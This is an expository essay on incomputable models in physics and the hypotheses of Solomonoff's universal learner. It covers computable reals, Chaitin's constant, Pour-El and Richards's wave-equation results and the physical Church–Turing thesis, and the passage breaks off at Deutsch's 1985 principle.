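# Incomputable Models in Physics and the Hypotheses of a Universal Learner

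## What it means for a number, an equation or a hypothesis to be computable

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. Its standard model of such a procedure is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Every program in an ordinary programming language corresponds to some Turing machine, so "program" can mean either. Textbooks now usually start with whole numbers, but Turing's paper dealt mainly with real numbers, the numbers physicists work with.

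Physicists write their laws as equations in which quantities such as a planet's position or a field's strength are real numbers. Almost all real numbers are incomputable, meaning that no Turing machine can produce them to arbitrary accuracy. In *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, the philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold asks whether the laws of physics are computable, given that physicists formulate them with the non-constructive methods of classical analysis, which can prove that something exists without providing a way to find it.

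In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting future data from past data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends it as a method for arbitrary problems of inductive inference, including scientific ones. But Solomonoff's learner assigns probability only to hypotheses that a program can generate, so it seems to leave out nearly all the numbers that physical theories allow. Whether it leaves out any physics depends on what "computable" means, which is defined differently for numbers, functions and hypotheses.

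### Numbers

A real number is computable if a single program, given any whole number n, returns a fraction within 2^-n of it. The square root of 2 is computable because a program can start with the interval from 1 to 2 and repeatedly halve it, squaring the midpoint to find which half contains the root. The first midpoint, 3/2, has the square 9/4, which is more than 2, so the root lies between 1 and 3/2. The next midpoint, 5/4, has the square 25/16, which is less than 2, so the root lies between 5/4 and 3/2. After n halvings the interval has width 2^-n, and the program can return either endpoint. The decimals of √2 never end or repeat, but the program only has to return one fraction for each n.

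The French mathematician Émile Borel gave nearly this definition in 1912 (Avigad and Brattka, 2012, *Computability and analysis*). He deliberately ignored how long a calculation might take, provided that it ended, and computability theorists have done the same ever since. Turing at first required a machine that writes out the digits of the number, but he switched to approximations in a 1937 correction because the digits can be hard to settle. If the approximations run 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on, there may be no stage at which a program can safely output the first binary digit, because a later approximation could fall just above or just below one half. The same numbers are computable under both definitions, but no single program can convert every approximating program into one that prints digits.

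Turing showed that π, e and all real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients are computable. Most other numbers with names are computable too. But computable numbers are rare. Each is computed by a program, which is a finite text, and all finite texts can be put in a list, so the computable numbers can be listed too. If we cover the first number on the list with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on, the intervals have total length at most ε, which can be as small as we like. A point picked uniformly at random from a line segment is therefore incomputable with probability one.

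Counting of this kind proves that incomputable numbers exist without exhibiting any. Ernst Specker exhibited one in 1949, and the modern version of his construction starts from the programs themselves. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and onwards. The question whether program j ever halts is undecidable: no single program answers it correctly for every j. A program can still list those that do halt. It runs program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and writes down the number of each program that stops, once only. Let a(k) be the k-th number on this list, and let

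x = Σ 2^-a(k),

where the sum runs over the whole list. Each term is a fraction that the listing program will eventually produce, and since no number appears twice the total cannot exceed 1.

Suppose some program could compute x. Then anyone could find out whether program j halts. They would use the program to get a fraction within 2^-(j+2) of x, then run the list until the partial sum comes within 2^-(j+1) of that fraction, as it eventually must. The partial sum is then below x by at most 2^-(j+2) + 2^-(j+1), which is three quarters of 2^-j. Adding another 2^-j would take the sum above x, so if j has not yet appeared on the list, it never will. This would decide the halting question, which Turing proved impossible, so x is incomputable.

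The number x is incomputable because no computable function bounds how far down the list each j in the set appears. The logician Robin Gandy, in *On the Impossibility of Using Analogue Machines*, calls the function that gives each j's place on the list the waiting-time function. Without a computable bound on these places, a program can produce partial sums that get ever closer to x from below, but it cannot compute how far they are from x. Numbers that a program can approximate ever more closely from below are called lower semicomputable.

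Chaitin's constant, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is the best-known number of this type. It is the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, eventually halts when it reads its program bit by bit from the tosses of a fair coin. The programs are in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A particular program of n bits has probability 2^-n of coming up, so the constant equals the sum of 2^-n over all halting programs, where n is the program's length. Its exact value depends on the programming language.

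The number x and Chaitin's constant hold the same information, but Chaitin's constant holds it much more compactly. The j-th binary digit of x is 1 exactly when program j halts, and these digits are highly redundant. Anyone who knows how many of the first 1,000 programs halt, a figure that fits into ten bits, can run them all until that many have stopped and so recover 1,000 digits. By much the same argument, the first n bits of Chaitin's constant are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt, but no program substantially shorter than n bits can print those n bits.

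### Functions and equations

An equation in physics usually turns some numbers into others, so its computability needs a separate definition. A function of a real variable is computable if a program can approximate its output within any requested error, given a good enough approximation of the input. For example, to compute x² within 2^-n for x between 0 and 1, a program can take a fraction within 2^-(n+2) of x and square it. The error is then less than 2^-n. Borel had already seen that computing a function this way requires knowing how much its value can change when the variable changes slightly.

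Under this definition, the approximations may come from any source, such as another program or a measuring instrument, and the number they approximate may be incomputable. For example, squaring is a computable function even though the square of Chaitin's constant is an incomputable number.

Every computable function is continuous. Brattka, in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016), credits this theorem to Borel, who had to argue informally because nobody had yet defined an algorithm. A function with a jump shows why the theorem holds. Let f(x) be 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x, and suppose a program computes f. If the program receives the number 0 as the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on, it must at some point output an answer within 1/4 of the true value, 1. By then it has read only finitely many approximations, the finest of them accurate to, say, 2^-20. These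 approximations fit the number -2^-21 equally well, so the program would give the same output for that number, where the correct value is 0.

For the same reason, no program can decide whether a real number equals zero, even when it is given the code of a program that computes the number. For each j, let z(j) be 2^-t if program j halts at step t, and 0 if it never halts. Every z(j) is computable: to find it within 2^-n, run program j for n steps, return 2^-t if it has halted at step t, and otherwise return 0. A general test for zero would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no program can do. *Computability and analysis* reports that Borel remarked on the difficulty in 1912 and that H. Gordon Rice later proved that equality of computable numbers is undecidable. A program can still confirm that a number differs from zero when it does, by computing fine enough approximations.

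The jump function is incomputable only in a mild sense. Its value at every computable point is 0 or 1, both computable numbers, but no single program works for all inputs. A discontinuity in a physical model is therefore not, by itself, a case of a computable cause with an incomputable effect.

### Hypotheses

For a learner of Solomonoff's type, a hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, and the data are bits. Measurements are easy to turn into bits. Szudzik (2022), in *Semantics of Computable Physical Models*, points out that experimenters in practice record every measurement as a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and that any such string can be encoded as a whole number. To combine readings into one number, he uses the formula ½((a+b)² + 3a + b), which gives each pair of whole numbers a and b a number of its own. A projectile that has travelled 10 metres after 2 seconds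 yields the pair (2, 10) and so the number 80. Written in binary, with some convention to mark where each number ends, a laboratory's readings form one growing string of 0s and 1s, and the learner must give probabilities for the next bit.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any problem of inductive inference can be converted into this form. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, grants that the set-up is universal only to the extent that other learning problems can be coded back into it. Even when the conversion works, it leaves out the real-valued state of a physical system. The string contains only the readings, and a law of nature matters only through the probabilities that it gives to them, together with assumptions about the starting conditions and the instruments. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this because they hold that good decisions need predictions and not models. A physicist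 may reasonably want to know the true law, and not merely to forecast as well as someone who knew it.

The probabilities μ(x) that an infinite bit sequence begins with x, for every finite string x, determine a probability measure over such sequences. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 add up to that of x. The measure is computable if a program can calculate μ(x) to any accuracy for every x. A deterministic hypothesis is the special case that puts all the probability on one computable sequence. If each bit is an independent coin toss that gives 1 with probability p, a string with r ones and s zeros has probability p^r (1-p)^s. This measure is computable exactly when p is a computable number, so it is incomputable when p is Chaitin's constant.

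Fair coin tossing, with p = 1/2, is one of the simplest computable measures, giving every string of length t probability 2^-t. Yet almost every infinite sequence of fair tosses is incomputable. The programs that print infinite sequences can be listed, so there are only countably many computable sequences. Each has probability zero under fair tossing, so together they also have probability zero. This is consistent with the measure being computable, because the hypothesis specifies probabilities, and a program can compute these without being able to produce the outcomes. An incomputable sequence of readings, even if somebody could recognise it as such, would therefore not by itself be evidence against the view that the world follows a computable hypothesis. Anyone who argues from randomness in nature that computable models fail has to explain why the probabilities, and not just the results,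 are incomputable.

A learner that does not know which measure is right can average over many. Take a countable class of measures μ_1, μ_2, μ_3 and so on, give each a positive weight w(i) so that the weights add up to 1, and define

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μ_i(x).

This weighted average, or mixture, is itself a measure, and its prediction for the next bit is the ratio of ξ for the string with that bit added to ξ for the string so far. For example, a mixture might contain two hypotheses, a fair coin and the sequence of all ones, each with weight 1/2. After ten ones in a row, the fair coin contributes 1/2 × 1/1024 to ξ and the other hypothesis contributes 1/2. The evidence then favours "all ones" by 1024 to 1, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of about 0.9995. If a 0 ever appears, the all-ones hypothesis contributes nothing to ξ from then on.

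Since no term of the sum is negative, ξ(x) is never smaller than any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μ_i(x), for every string x and every i.

The mixture dominates every member of the class, meaning that it gives each string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the member gives it. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that if the data come from some member of the class, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Dominance also limits how much worse the mixture's predictions can be than any member's, whatever the source of the data.

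The class has to be countable, because positive weights on uncountably many hypotheses cannot add up to 1. The computable measures meet this condition, since each has a program and there are only countably many programs. A mixture of all of them therefore exists as a mathematical object, and this reasoning makes it the natural candidate for a universal mixture. Sterkenburg notes that it is one of several models for prediction that Solomonoff proposed in his 1964 paper. Solomonoff's best-known prior uses a machine much like the one behind Chaitin's constant. The machine runs a program made of coin tosses, and the prior assigns x the probability that the output begins with x. Hypotheses with short programs get large weights. Because some programs stop producing output, the probabilities may add up to less than one, so they form a semimeasure.

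### Three senses in which a physical model may be incomputable

People who call a physical theory incomputable may mean any of three things, and an argument that is sound for one meaning can fail for another.

In sense (a), the model contains arbitrary real parameters or initial values. A body moving at constant speed v covers the distance vt in time t, so if v is an incomputable number, the distance covered after one second is also incomputable. Multiplication is a computable function, so the incomputability comes entirely from v. If the real numbers of physics are taken literally, every continuous theory is incomputable in this sense for almost every value of every parameter. If a coin's bias can be any real number between 0 and 1, a learner restricted to computable measures leaves out almost all possible biases, though there are computable biases arbitrarily close to each one it leaves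 out.

In a chaotic system small errors grow quickly, but the rule from initial state to prediction remains computable. If the error doubles every second, a program needs only about t more binary digits of the initial state to predict t seconds ahead. Such a system can reveal the digits of its initial value one after another. If that value was picked uniformly at random, the digits behave like tosses of a fair coin, for which there is a computable measure.

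Sense (b) is stricter because every number and function that goes into the model is computable, but the solution is not. In *Computability and noncomputability in classical analysis*, Pour-El and Richards (1983) systematically asked which basic operations of analysis lead from the computable to the incomputable, especially those that occur in physics. Differentiation is one, since John Myhill constructed a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose derivative is continuous but incomputable. Specker found a computable function on the same interval that reaches its maximum at an incomputable point. According to *Computability and analysis*, the wave equation can also take computable initial data to an incomputable solution. The data in such a case contain only a finite amount of information, and a physicist could write the law and the initial state on a single page, yet no program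 could generate the solution. If such a solution also affected instrument readings, a hypothesis with a short and exact mathematical statement would lie outside the learner's class. Sense (b) is therefore a much more serious problem for Solomonoff's restriction than sense (a).

In sense (c), the third, some question about the model's long-run behaviour is undecidable. An example is a Turing machine built out of gears and levers, with as much tape as it needs. A program can calculate the position of every gear at every moment, so neither (a) nor (b) applies. But no program can decide, for every initial setting, whether the gears will ever come to rest. The question covers all future time, so an observer who has watched the gears turn for a million years still doesn't know whether they will stop. Every prediction about a finite stretch of readings remains computable, so sense (c) alone does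 not exclude a hypothesis from those available to a learner that predicts one bit after another.

Senses (b) and (c) can overlap when physicists define a quantity as a limit over infinite time. Specker's sum shows how such a limit can be incomputable even though each partial sum is an ordinary fraction. Long-run averages of a quantity in a dynamical system pose a similar difficulty. V'yugin, and independently Avigad and Simic, showed that although these averages converge, no program can in general compute how fast. A program can compute the rate if the system is ergodic, meaning that it doesn't divide into separate parts with no trajectory passing between them.

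## Differential equations with computable data and incomputable solutions

In 1974 the logician Georg Kreisel asked whether every number that a physical theory makes observable has to be computable, at least from the data that determine it. Myhill had published a computable function with an incomputable derivative in 1971. A physical process that turned a quantity into its own rate of change could therefore produce an incomputable effect from computable data. This possibility was surprising for classical physics, because its equations are short, their coefficients are computable and engineers routinely solve them on computers.

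The current through an ideal capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it. In *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, Boche and Pohl (2022) give a computable voltage signal whose rate of change at a computable moment is incomputable, so the current at that moment would be incomputable too. In this example, someone has to impose the voltage at every moment. The wave equation in three dimensions provides a stronger example, because the law of motion determines everything that follows from a single initial state.

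### A computable function with an incomputable slope

Recall the list of all programs that halt, in which a(k) is the k-th number, and the incomputable number x = Σ 2^-a(k). The following function does the same job as Myhill's, and its derivative is easy to write down:

f(r) = Σ 2^-(a(k)+k) sin(2^k (r − 1)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Each term is a ripple. As k grows the ripples get lower and also much shorter.

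The function f is computable. Since a(k) is at least 1, the k-th ripple is never higher than 2^-(k+1), so all the ripples after the n-th add up to at most 2^-(n+1). To compute f(r) to within 2^-n, a program computes a(1) to a(n) and adds the values of the first n ripples at r, with a total rounding error below 2^-(n+1).

Differentiating a ripple multiplies it by 2^k, which exactly cancels the factor 2^-k in its height:

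f'(r) = Σ 2^-a(k) cos(2^k (r − 1)).

The coefficients 2^-a(k) sum to the finite number x, so the series converges uniformly. This justifies differentiating term by term and makes f' continuous. At r = 1 every cosine equals 1, so f'(1) = x.

Suppose program 3 runs for so long that it is the millionth to appear on the list. The millionth ripple then has a height of 2^-1,000,003, which is negligible when computing f to a million binary places, but its slope at r = 1 is 1/8. A program that has added up the first 999,999 ripples has computed f almost exactly, but it has no way to detect that the slope is still missing 1/8.

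A program can still approximate the slope. The ratio (f(1+h) − f(1))/h approaches f'(1) as h shrinks, and a program can compute the ratio for every fraction h. Boche and Pohl use this to show that the slope of a computable, continuously differentiable function at a computable point is always limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to it but need not indicate when they are close.

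If f had a second derivative that never exceeded some whole number M in absolute value, the ratio would differ from the slope by at most Mh/2. A program with M written into it could then compute the slope to any requested accuracy by choosing a small enough h, and such a program exists even if nobody knows the right M. So a computable function on a closed interval can have an incomputable derivative only if it is not twice continuously differentiable.

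### How a focusing wave takes a derivative

In units where waves travel at speed 1, the wave equation sets the acceleration of the wave's height u at each point equal to the sum of its second derivatives in the three directions of space. The wave starts at rest, with a height that depends only on the distance r from a centre. We use f as the starting height, but first modify it near r = 0, because a spherically symmetric function with a non-zero slope there comes to a point, like the tip of a cone. We multiply f by a smooth computable function that equals 0 for r below 1/4 and 1 for r above 1/2, and keep the name f for the product. This leaves f unchanged near r = 1. Since r is the square root of a sum of squares, the starting height is a computable function of the three coordinates.

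For a spherically symmetric wave, r times u obeys the wave equation in one dimension, whose solutions consist of two shapes that travel in opposite directions without changing. This gives, for r smaller than t,

u(r,t) = [(t+r) f(t+r) − (t−r) f(t−r)] / 2r.

The right-hand side is the rise of the function s·f(s) between s = t−r and s = t+r, divided by the length of that interval. As r shrinks to 0 it becomes the derivative of s·f(s) at s = t, so at the centre

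u(0,t) = f(t) + t f'(t).

Boche and Pohl reach the same formula by averaging the starting wave over a sphere of radius t. At time 1, the part of the wave that started at distance 1 from the centre arrives there from all directions at once. Since f(1) = 0, the height at the centre is then f'(1), which is x. No program can compute this height, even though the starting wave, the law, the place and the time are all computable.

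In one dimension, computable starting data give a computable solution to the wave equation. If a string starts at rest with height F, its height at position x and time t is ½[F(x+t) + F(x−t)]. This is the average of two starting heights, and the average of two computable numbers is computable. A starting velocity adds an integral, which is also computable. The derivative in the three-dimensional solution arises because a wave can converge on a point from a surrounding shell, which cannot happen on a string.

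The original theorem, from Pour-El and Richards's *The wave equation with computable initial data* (1981), is that a computable, continuously differentiable wave starting at rest can evolve into one whose heights at time 1 do not form a computable function. The example is such a case, because a computable function maps computable points to computable numbers and the wave's height at its centre is x, which is incomputable. It is a mild case because the solution contains no derivative for r greater than 0, so the height is computable at every computable point away from the centre at every computable time. Pour-El and Ning Zhong later found a much worse case. According to Weihrauch and Zhong's *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999), it also has a computable start and a unique solution, which the title of Pour-El and Zhong's 1997 paper describes as "nowhere computable".

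These waves solve the equation only in a generalised sense. The equation contains second derivatives, and f does not have continuous ones near r = 1, since otherwise its slope there would be computable. The solution starting from f is the continuous function that smooth solutions approach as their starting waves approach f in both height and slope. Physicists routinely accept such solutions. A plucked guitar string, for example, starts with a corner, where its shape has no second derivative. But if we require the second derivatives to exist and be continuous from the start, the wave's height is computable at every computable place and time.

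### Ordinary differential equations

An ordinary differential equation describes quantities that depend on time alone, such as the position of a particle. Two years before the wave paper, Pour-El and Richards published an ordinary differential equation y' = F(t,y), with F computable, that has no computable solution. By Peano's theorem, an equation of this form has a solution, at least for a short time, whenever F is continuous, but it may have more than one. For instance, if y' = 3y^(2/3) and y starts at 0, y can stay at 0 forever or follow the curve y = t³.

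Keijo Ruohonen showed in a 1996 paper on Peano's theorem that when the solution is unique, it is computable. Using finer and finer grids, a program can calculate bands that are certain to contain every solution and that close in on the set of all solutions. If there is only one solution, the width of the band shrinks to zero, and the program can stop as soon as the width falls below 2^-n. If there are several, the band stays wide, and the program has no rule for choosing one.

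The 1979 equation must therefore have several solutions, none of them computable. This makes it an odd answer to Kreisel's question, because a theory with this equation as its law would permit only incomputable courses of events but wouldn't determine which one occurs. Most physicists would probably regard such a law as incomplete and look for the missing condition that selects one solution.

Graça, Zhong and Buescu, in *An ordinary differential equation defined by a computable function*, object that neither of Pour-El and Richards's two examples is "genuine", because the ordinary differential equation lacks a unique solution and the wave equation lacks a stable one. In their own example, which has neither fault, a particle starts at 0 and moves along a line with a speed that depends only on its position. They choose the speeds so that the k-th unit of distance takes a time of exactly 2^-a(k).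 The particle has therefore covered every finite distance by time Σ 2^-a(k), which is x again, and after that the solution no longer exists. The speed can be an infinitely differentiable function of position whose derivatives are all computable.

Before time x, the particle's position is computable at every computable moment. For any fraction q smaller than x, a program can confirm that the solution lasts beyond time q by following the particle that far. If q is larger than x, the program follows the particle across ever more distance in ever smaller steps of time and never reaches time q. No program can decide for every q whether the solution lasts that long, because it could then compute x, which is incomputable, by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

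The example requires the particle's speed to grow without bound, which makes it less physically plausible. It would also have little effect on a learner. Suppose an instrument checks once a second whether the particle is still on the line. The readings change at most once, from yes to no, and any such sequence is computable. To extract the digits of x, an experimenter would have to repeat the run with finer and finer timing.

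### The First Main Theorem

In *Noncomputability in analysis and physics*, Pour-El and Richards (1983) found the exact condition under which computable data give computable solutions for linear equations, in which the sum of two solutions is again a solution. The condition depends on the norm, which is a measure of a function's size. The uniform norm is the function's greatest absolute value, and other norms use averages or include the slopes. A function is computable with respect to a norm if a program can produce, for every n, a simple function, such as a polynomial with rational coefficients, that is within 2^-n of it in that norm.

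An operator turns one function into another, as the wave equation turns the wave at time 0 into the wave at time 1. It is bounded if the size of the output is never more than some fixed multiple of the size of the input. Hertling, in *Computable Analysis via Representations*, states the theorem for linear operators that meet two conditions. A program must be able to compute the operator's effect on a list of simple functions whose combinations come arbitrarily close to every function in the space. The operator must also be closed: if a sequence of inputs converges and the outputs converge too, then the limit of the outputs is the output for the limit. Under these conditions,

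- a bounded operator turns every computable function into a computable function;
- an unbounded operator turns at least one computable function into an incomputable one.

To prove the first half, let a program approximate a computable function by a simple one within 2^-m of it, and compute the bounded operator's effect on the simple function. The operator multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor, so a large enough m makes the result as accurate as required. The proof of the second half generalises the construction of f. If an operator is unbounded, there are inputs of size 2^-k whose outputs have size 1 or more. The sum of these inputs, with weights 2^-a(k), converges at a known rate, but the corresponding sum of outputs converges with no computable rate. The full proof has to ensure that the outputs don't cancel.

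In the uniform norm, the wave equation's solution operator is unbounded. A starting wave of 2^-20 sin(2^20 (r−1)), cut off near the centre as before, is nowhere higher than a millionth, yet it focuses to a height of 1 at time 1. The heat equation's operator is bounded, because the temperature at a later time is an average of the starting temperatures and so can't exceed the highest of them. The survey *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory* explains that heat therefore always spreads computably from computable initial conditions, but waves may not.

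Myrvold stresses that a linear operator is bounded exactly when it is continuous, so the theorem resembles Borel's for functions of a real variable in requiring that small errors in the data lead to small errors in the solution. He uses Jacques Hadamard's classic example of a violation. Laplace's equation in the plane sets the sum of the two second derivatives of u to zero. Let u be 0 along the line x = 0, and let its rate of change across that line be sin(ny)/n. At distance 1 from the line, the solution reaches a height of roughly e^n/(2n²). As n grows, the data shrink towards zero and the solution grows without limit. Hadamard's problem is much worse than the wave equation, because the derivatives of the data of any fixed order grow only like powers of n, while the solution grows exponentially. Bounding any fixed number of derivatives of the data therefore would not keep the solution small,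 whereas bounding one is enough for the wave equation.

### Supplying the slopes

Pour-El and Richards knew that their result depended on the norm. *Re: non-computable waves* (Ketland, 2000) summarises the part of their 1989 book where they prove that the wave equation preserves computability if the norm is based on a wave's energy. This energy is calculated by adding up the squares of the wave's slopes and velocity over all of space. Since the wave equation conserves energy, the operator is bounded in this norm.

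However low the k-th ripple of f is, its slopes reach up to 2^-a(k), so its energy is proportional to 4^-a(k). A program that adds up the ripples has no computable bound on the energy of those it has not yet added. The starting wave f is therefore incomputable in the energy norm, and the theorem about energy does not apply to it.

In Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong's framework, a program computes with particular information about a function rather than with the function itself. A program that receives approximations only to the heights of the starting wave can't compute the later wave, but it can if it also receives approximations to the slopes. Their general theorem, as Hertling presents it, covers starting waves with k continuous derivatives, for any k ≥ 1. From approximations to all of these derivatives, and to the first k−1 derivatives of the starting velocity, a program can compute the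 solution and its first k−1 derivatives. It therefore computes one derivative fewer than it receives for the starting wave. In Sobolev norms, which measure a function together with its derivatives using averaged squares, no derivative is lost.

The later wave is therefore computable whenever the starting height, its slopes and the starting velocity are. Selivanova and Selivanov (2017), in *Computing solution operators of boundary-value problems for some linear hyperbolic systems*, extend such results to waves in a box and to the equations of elasticity and electromagnetism. They use the same method as engineers, replacing space and time with a grid and shrinking its spacing. They require the first and second derivatives of the starting data to stay below a fixed bound, which serves the same purpose as M did for f.

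In *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Weihrauch (2000) considers three ways to build a "wave computer" that would use the Pour-El and Richards wave to calculate what no Turing machine can. The first is to prepare the starting wave exactly, which would mean satisfying infinitely many conditions at once. The second is to prepare a series of waves whose heights converge to the right ones, but because the operator is not continuous in the uniform norm, their heights at time 1 need not converge. The third is to prepare waves whose heights and slopes both converge to the right ones. The results then converge to the incomputable wave, but the builder needs a list of increasingly accurate slopes, which no program can supply. Weihrauch thinks it very unlikely that such a machine could work, even with highly idealised measurements.

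### Quantum evolution

Most of the results for quantum mechanics establish computability. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, reports a 1983 theorem of John Baez that, for any number of particles that attract or repel each other by electric forces, the system's energy operator and its evolution in time are both computable. Weihrauch's message describes a proof by Zhong that, for a single particle under an external force, a program can compute the later state from approximations to the time, the initial state and the force.

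The First Main Theorem explains why quantum evolution preserves computability. The standard norm of a quantum state is the square root of the integral of the wave function's squared magnitude. That integral is the total probability of finding the particle somewhere, which stays at 1, so evolution over any fixed time is a bounded operator.

Measured in the energy norm, classical waves are as well behaved as quantum ones, so Pratt goes too far in concluding that the Pour-El and Richards result depends on the physics being classical. Conversely, quantum evolution is unbounded if one measures a wave function by its greatest height. A narrow peak in the wave function of a free particle spreads out and gets lower, and the narrower the peak, the lower it is after one second. The equation also permits the reverse, in which a very low, broad wave gathers into a tall peak. By the First Main Theorem,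 some state with computable heights would then evolve into one with incomputable heights.

The main difference is that quantum theory gives a reason to prefer the standard norm. Two states that are close in this norm give nearly the same probabilities for every measurement, and these probabilities are the theory's predictions. A learner of Solomonoff's type also predicts probabilities, so the standard norm is the relevant one for it.

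Two further theorems of Pour-El and Richards concern the eigenvalues of operators, which in quantum mechanics are the values a measurement can yield, such as the energy levels of an atom. Under mild conditions, which all the standard operators of physics meet, each eigenvalue is a computable number. But there are operators for which no program can list all the eigenvalues. There is also an operator that has 0 as an eigenvalue but for which none of the corresponding states is computable. Both negative results show only that such operators exist, not that the operator of any known atom or molecule is among them.

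### Whether a program can recognise the harmful cases

Simulation software often returns a warning when it cannot guarantee its result, but Boche and Pohl prove that no program can read a description of a starting wave and determine whether the height at the centre will be computable. Even a one-sided test is impossible, because no program halts for exactly the starting waves that lead to a computable height, or for exactly those that lead to an incomputable one.

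Both proofs rely on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every computable number, whether it is zero. Suppose a test halted for exactly the harmless waves. Take a harmful wave and multiply it by a computable number λ ≥ 0. The resulting wave is flat, and therefore harmless, if λ = 0, and harmful otherwise. Run the test on this wave while computing λ more and more precisely to check whether it is positive. The test halts if λ = 0, and the check halts if λ > 0, so running both would decide whether λ is zero.

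For the opposite test, Boche and Pohl blur the harmful wave over a width of λ. Any blurring makes the slopes computable, so the wave is harmful only if λ is exactly 0, and the rest of the argument is the same. A slight blur barely changes the heights, so every harmful wave of this kind has harmless ones arbitrarily close to it in the uniform norm. Multiplying a harmful wave by a tiny λ produces harmful waves arbitrarily close to the flat one.

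### How much depends on the norm and the data

The wave equation is incomputable in sense (b), with computable data and an incomputable solution, if the initial data consist only of the height and velocity at each point. In that case, f is a computable state with an incomputable future. If the data also include the slopes, the initial state is already incomputable, and the solution's incomputability comes from the data. This is sense (a), as with a body that moves at an incomputable speed. Kreisel's question allowed for outcomes that are computable from the data, and the wave equation meets this weaker condition when the slopes are included.

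There is a good physical argument for the second description. Physicists care about energy and can measure it, and a description that gives no way to calculate the energy in a wave's ripples leaves out something that affects what the wave will do. But the uniform norm is a natural choice for anyone who thinks of a field as a value at every point, and mathematics does not settle which description to use. Including the slopes does not make the example harder to state, since a physicist can still define f, and with it the height at the centre, on a single page. But a coin whose bias is Chaitin's constant can also be defined that briefly. The wave differed from the coin because a program could generate its initial state, and no program can do so once that state includes the slopes.

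The incomputability also disappears if one asks for the average height over a small ball instead of the height at a point. For the wave that starts as f, multiplying the formula for u(r,1) by r² cancels the division by 2r. Integrating from 0 to the radius of the ball then gives an integral of f itself, which a program can compute if the radius is computable. The same holds for every computable starting wave, including the one that Pour-El and Zhong constructed, because averaging the later wave over balls gives the same result as averaging the starting wave and then letting it evolve, and the averaged starting wave has computable slopes. A program could therefore predict, to any accuracy, the readings of a detector of fixed size that responds to the average height around it. As the ball shrinks, the averages around the centre approach x, but at no computable rate.

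Graça and colleagues' result about an escaping particle does not depend on the choice of norm in this way. The particle's initial state is a single number, 0, and the law governing its motion is as smooth as possible. The incomputable number is the time at which infinitely many events have all taken place, and it would disappear from the model if the particle's speed had any upper limit.

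## The view that physical law is computable even where its models are not

Someone can accept all of these theorems and still believe that nature is computable, because the theorems are about equations, while a learner's data come from the world that the equations describe. If a program could, in principle, calculate the probabilities of everything that instruments will ever record, a learner restricted to computable hypotheses would still have the true one in its class. The class would exclude some textbook models, but only ones that are wrong in their finest details.

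This view, if correct, would be the best defence of Solomonoff's restriction, because the restriction would not exclude the true physical law. The view rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which has versions of very different strength.

### Bold and modest forms of the thesis

The original Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing proposed in 1936, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a human clerk could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Logicians have good evidence for this, since many different definitions of an algorithm turned out to cover the same functions. But that evidence has no bearing on waves or atoms, so a thesis about physics needs separate evidence.

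In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Piccinini (2011) distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The bold form holds that a Turing machine can compute every physical process, and the modest form that it can compute every function that a physical system can compute. Piccinini defends only the modest form, which he limits to processes that a finite observer could use to find the values of a function.

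Suppose a star flickered in a pattern that no program can generate, and nobody could use it to answer any definite question. The star would refute the bold thesis but not the modest one. A learner limited to computable hypotheses would have no correct hypothesis for the star's data, so Solomonoff's restriction needs the bold thesis. Another drawback of the modest thesis is that it depends on what counts as computing. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, argue that the same system often carries out infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer translates its physical states into symbols.

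Piccinini objects that the bold form fails in any continuous world, because most physical quantities would have incomputable values and a Turing machine can receive only countably many different inputs. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir avoid this objection with a weaker thesis, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Adding two incomputable numbers is not a counterexample to this version, since addition is a computable function.

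That reply saves the bold thesis but makes it less useful to a learner of Solomonoff's type. A program can simulate a body that moves at an incomputable speed only if it receives better and better approximations to the speed as input. Hypotheses in the learner's class receive no such input, so the defence also needs a reason to think that speeds, masses and starting positions are never incomputable.

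For random processes, the learner needs a weaker assumption than the bold thesis. Copeland and Shagrir point out that a source of truly random bits would refute the thesis if it could run without limit, because infinite random sequences are incomputable, as Church showed in 1940. A learner that predicts probabilities can handle such a source, just as it can handle fair coin tossing, as long as the readings follow a computable measure.

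Even the modest thesis has been challenged. In some solutions of Einstein's equations for gravity, one traveller's endless life lies entirely in the past of a second traveller who has waited only an hour. Copeland and Shagrir describe a machine that exploits this. A computer with the first traveller runs a program and signals the second traveller if the program halts. If no signal has arrived after an hour, the program never halts. The answers for all programs, listed in order, would form a sequence that no program can generate. István Németi and his colleagues have worked out how such a machine could use a huge, slowly rotating black hole. Critics reply that the signal could arrive with enough energy to destroy the receiver, and that an endless calculation needs unlimited memory. Németi's group has proposed answers to both objections. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether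 either thesis is true.

### Deutsch's principle and Wolfram's conditions

Two physicists independently proposed theses about the computability of physics in 1985. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed the principle that a universal computing machine working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Working by finite means requires that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step, that this motion depends only on a finite part of the machine, and that the rule for the motion can be stated finitely. A simulation is perfect if every possible experiment on it gives the same outcome probabilities as the corresponding experiment on the original.

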